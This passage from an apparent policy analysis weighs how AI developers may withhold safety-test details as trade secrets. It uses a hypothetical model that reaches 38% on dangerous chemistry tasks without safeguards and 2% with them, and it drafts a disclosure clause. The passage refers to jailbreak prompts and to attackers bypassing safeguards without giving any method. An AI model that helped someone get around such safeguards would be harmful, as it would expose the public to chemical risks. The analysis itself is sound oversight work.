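| Successful prompts | Withhold for security | Arguable | Withhold for security | Withhold for security |
| Customer contract | Leave out, since no duty covers it | Withhold | Withhold | Arguable, probably withhold |

The rules lead to the same result more often than the dispute over secrecy suggests. None of them requires the company to disclose its classifier or lets it withhold the 2% figure, which it wants to publish anyway. They differ mostly on whether it can withhold the 38% figure and the technique.

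Under SB 53, the company's lawyer could argue that the 38% is a trade secret because competitors could infer from it how capable the model is. The state's lawyer would answer that the statute requires a summary of results, and that this duty would mean little if a company could call any unwelcome result a secret. The state has the better argument. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns developers against redacting so much that their disclosures stop being useful, and notes that misleading disclosures may lead to civil liability. SB 53 still lets the company try to write a summary that omits the 38%.

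Under the serious-prejudice test, lost customers count as harm, so the company starts with a stronger argument. It would probably still lose, because somebody who sees only the 2% doesn't have a balanced understanding of the model. The test is a poor fit for the prompts, because the main reason to withhold them is that attackers could use them, whether or not the company loses money. The European standards have a separate security ground, which would be a better basis for withholding them.

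Excluding findings from the exemption settles the argument over the 38%, but lawyers could still disagree about whether the technique is part of the finding. Lawyers have argued for years about how far the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) exclusion for health and safety studies reaches. In 2012 the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, argued for weighing the competing interests before disclosure. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, replied that the Act doesn't allow such balancing. Even after the 2016 reform, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell argued that the EPA was misreading the Act by routinely publishing full study reports. An AI law should therefore specify how much of the method counts as part of a finding.

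The override arguably applies to the contract, because Hattingh's wording covers how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and a March deadline gives this company a reason to launch before its testers are satisfied. A sensible reviewer might have the company disclose that a large contract depends on the launch date, but let it keep the customer's name and the price secret.

### Why the 2% misleads on its own

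Another company's model might complete 2% of the same tasks with no safeguards, because it has little knowledge of chemistry. If both companies publish only the 2% figure, the models look equally safe.

Let *q* be the share of attackers who get around the safeguards completely. On average, attackers using the first model complete

38*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 36*q* per cent of the tasks.

If a tenth of them get around the safeguards, the average is 5.6%, and if half do, it is 20%. If somebody steals the model and removes its safeguards, the average is 38%. The weaker model stays at 2% in all three cases.

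The two models also need different precautions. For a dangerous model that reliably refuses harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues think a company may be able to sell restricted access through its own servers. It shouldn't release the weights, and it would need highly reliable safeguards before letting customers retrain the model. An official who sees only the 2% figure has no reason to ask about these precautions.

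Publishing only the 38% would also mislead, because the safeguards stop the model on 72 of the 76 tasks it could otherwise complete. Publishing the 15% beside the 2% might be worse than publishing the 2% alone, because it would look like full disclosure even though the company knows the 15% is too low. If the company's framework requires stronger security above 20%, readers would also wrongly conclude that the model falls below that threshold. California's ban on misleading statements would probably cover this, but the state would first have to find out about the 38%.

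### Publishing the 38% without the technique

The company could write:

> Without safeguards, the model completed 76 of 200 tasks (38%, 95% confidence interval about 31% to 45%), compared with 30 (15%) in standard testing. The higher result comes from a prompting technique that the company is withholding as a trade secret. Applying it took two chemists 40 hours and required no retraining. With safeguards on, the model completed 4 tasks (2%).

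A competitor would learn that some prompting technique more than doubles the score, but not how the technique works. That might encourage it to look for one. Other developers would also learn that their own tests may be underestimating their models.

The STREAM standard supports this kind of disclosure by calling for results under different testing conditions. In its sample table, a model scored 47.3% in the standard test, 52.6% with extra software around it, and 63.7% when testers also gave it more resources and kept the best of five attempts. The table shows how much the testing method affects the score without explaining how the extra software works.

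TSCA offers a way to stop companies from describing a secret too vaguely. A company that hides a chemical's identity must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the protected features (U.S. Code). "Prompting technique" is similarly specific here, while "proprietary method" would be too vague. The result would be close to the reading of TSCA that the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018) defended, in which the study is public and the chemical's identity is secret.

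### When the result makes no sense without the technique

If the technique instead relies on a chemist to pick the best of the model's answers at every step, the 38% may reflect the chemist's skill as much as the model's. Readers need to know this to judge what a novice could do. But explaining it would reveal the technique, which any competitor could copy the same day.

The company could report a range, such as that the model completed between 30% and 45% of the tasks. Readers would lose almost no information, because a test with 200 tasks is no more precise than that, but they still wouldn't know whether the result applies to novices. Ranges work better when the exact number is the secret. TSCA, for example, lets the EPA publish ranges when exact production volumes would reveal confidential information.

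An **outside evaluator** can confirm the result by studying the technique in confidence, repeating the test and publishing a statement such as "People without chemistry training should expect a result close to 15%." Readers get the answer to their main question, and the technique stays confidential. McCaslin and colleagues similarly allow a company to omit sensitive details of how it drew out a model's abilities if an independent party attests in the report that the work was rigorous.

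The evaluator should run its own tests. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate but could still endorse the conclusion, partly because it had evaluated the model itself. A law would also have to require the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

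**Delayed publication.** The company could keep the technique secret for a year and then publish it. It would have a year's lead over competitors, and other developers could then use the technique to check their own models. But customers choosing a model at launch would have to interpret the 38% without knowing the technique. Delay suits the successful prompts better, because the company can publish them once its classifier blocks them.

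**Disclosure to government.** Officials could read everything and demand stronger safeguards, but customers might never hear about the findings. California's confidential reports of critical safety incidents work this way, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Bowen and colleagues would have the government institute that receives the results write a public summary for the model card, which would put the institute in the outside evaluator's role.

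Confirmation is the best of the four at launch because it is the only one that reliably lets the public understand what the 38% means. A legislature could combine it with publishing the technique a year later.

### Seven drafting choices

The right-hand column shows which of the three positions could accept each choice.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only harm from copying | The company can't hide the 38% because customers would dislike it | Customers may overreact, and some companies may test less | Exclusionary and outside-review; permissive only if the worry is copying |
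| Exclude findings from commercial secrecy | Nobody has to argue about whether the 38% is valuable | A few findings reveal a real secret | Exclusionary; outside-review might accept a presumption of publication |
| Make the developer prove its claim | The developer has the evidence | Honest claims cost money to support | All three, though the permissive side would want an easy standard |
| Require a notice of each omission | Readers can ask about the missing item | The notice may give competitors a hint | Exclusionary and outside-review; some of the permissive side |
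| End secrecy after a year unless renewed | Stale secrets come out | Somebody has to review the renewals | All three, if renewal is possible |
| Show an outside reviewer the full text | The reviewer can spot a missing result | The reviewer may leak it | Outside-review and exclusionary; the permissive side might accept a government office |
| Set the penalty above the likely gain | False claims stop paying | Nervous companies may publish genuine secrets | All three, if it applies only to claims without a reasonable basis |

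Supporters of broad exemptions disagree with each other because their arguments require different rules. Those who want to protect test methods can accept a rule that counts only harm from copying, and they lose little from a notice that doesn't describe the method. Those who fear that publication discourages testing can accept neither that rule nor the notice, because their argument requires that a company be able to hide both a bad result and the fact that it ran the test.

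The burden of proof needn't be heavy for every item. Under TSCA, companies claiming confidentiality normally have to state that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering. A company official has to certify the statement. But companies don't have to supply supporting evidence for manufacturing processes, sales information or customers' names. An AI law could treat the classifier recipe and the contract the same way, leaving the reviewer more time for the 38% and the technique.

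The law also has to say what happens if the reviewer doesn't decide in time. The EPA has 90 days to rule on the confidentiality claims it reviews, and a claim stands if the agency misses the deadline. Such a rule would benefit companies whenever the reviewer was short of staff. For safety findings, the company should have to publish the 38% on time unless it has already won approval to withhold it.

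A useful notice can be short. Sato listed the cuts to METR's GPT-5 evaluation in three bullet points. The notice should also give the right reason for each omission. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR suggested changing one label from "public safety" to "public safety and operational security".

TSCA normally protects a confidentiality claim for ten years, which would be far too long for AI because a testing technique may be obsolete within months. A company can also renew a claim any number of times, though it has to show each time that it still needs secrecy. The EPA publishes a list of the confidentiality claims it has approved for chemical identities, with the date each one expires. A similar list for AI would let journalists and competitors ask for a technique on the day its protection ends.

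TSCA guards against leaks fairly well. Officials, contractors and, in some circumstances, doctors can see confidential information, but most people who knowingly disclose it without permission can be imprisoned for up to a year. An AI law could give the reviewer access on the same terms, with an exception for anything the regulator orders the company to publish.

Suppose the company would make a $40 million profit on its contract and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught if it hides the 38% result. A fine would have to exceed $160 million to make hiding the result unprofitable on average, because a quarter of $160 million is $40 million. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $250,000. A legislature could instead tie the fine to the profit, or raise the chance of detection by having the reviewer compare the published report with the full results.

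### An illustrative clause

These choices could lead to a clause like the following. It combines an exclusion for findings with outside review of everything else.

> **(a)** A developer must publish the result of every completed safety test, with and without safeguards, and any large change in a result caused by a new method.
>
> **(b)** A developer may withhold other information if a competitor could use it to copy or improve a product or test. It may withhold any information, except an overall result, that would materially help someone cause serious harm.
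>
> **(c)** If readers cannot understand a result without the withheld information, an evaluator assigned by the regulator must examine that information and publish a statement explaining the result. If no statement would be adequate, the regulator must order the developer to publish as much of the method as readers need.
>
> **(d)** The report must mark each omission and state its general nature, the ground for it, when it expires and whether it affects the report's conclusions.
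>
> **(e)** When the developer publishes the report, it must file the full text with the regulator and prove that each omission is justified. The regulator may show the text to the evaluator in confidence.
>
> **(f)** Permission to withhold information ends after 12 months, or earlier if the information becomes public or the reason for secrecy ends. The regulator may renew the permission if the developer shows a continuing need.
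>
> **(g)** A developer that withholds information without a reasonable basis must publish it and pay up to three times the profit gained by withholding it.

Under this clause, the company would publish the 38%, the 2% and the rise from 15%. It could withhold the recipe and the prompts, and it wouldn't have to mention the contract. In the harder version of the example, the evaluator would explain what the 38% means for novices, and the technique would stay secret for at least a year unless the idea behind it became public sooner.

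Lawyers would still dispute some points. A developer could stop a test halfway and say the test was never completed, so the regulator would need a definition that covers abandoned tests. "Large change" is also vague, although a rise from 15% to 38% would surely qualify. The triple penalty works only if the regulator can estimate the profit, which would be easy for a single $200 million contract but much harder for thousands of small subscriptions.

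A supporter of outside review who thinks paragraph (a) goes too far could amend it to let the developer ask the regulator for permission to withhold a result that reveals a genuine secret. The regulator would have to refuse whenever the public needs the result to understand a catastrophic risk, so the company in the example would still have to publish its 38%. A supporter of the permissive view would have to remove paragraph (a), and the company could then again publish only the 2%, subject to the ban on misleading statements.
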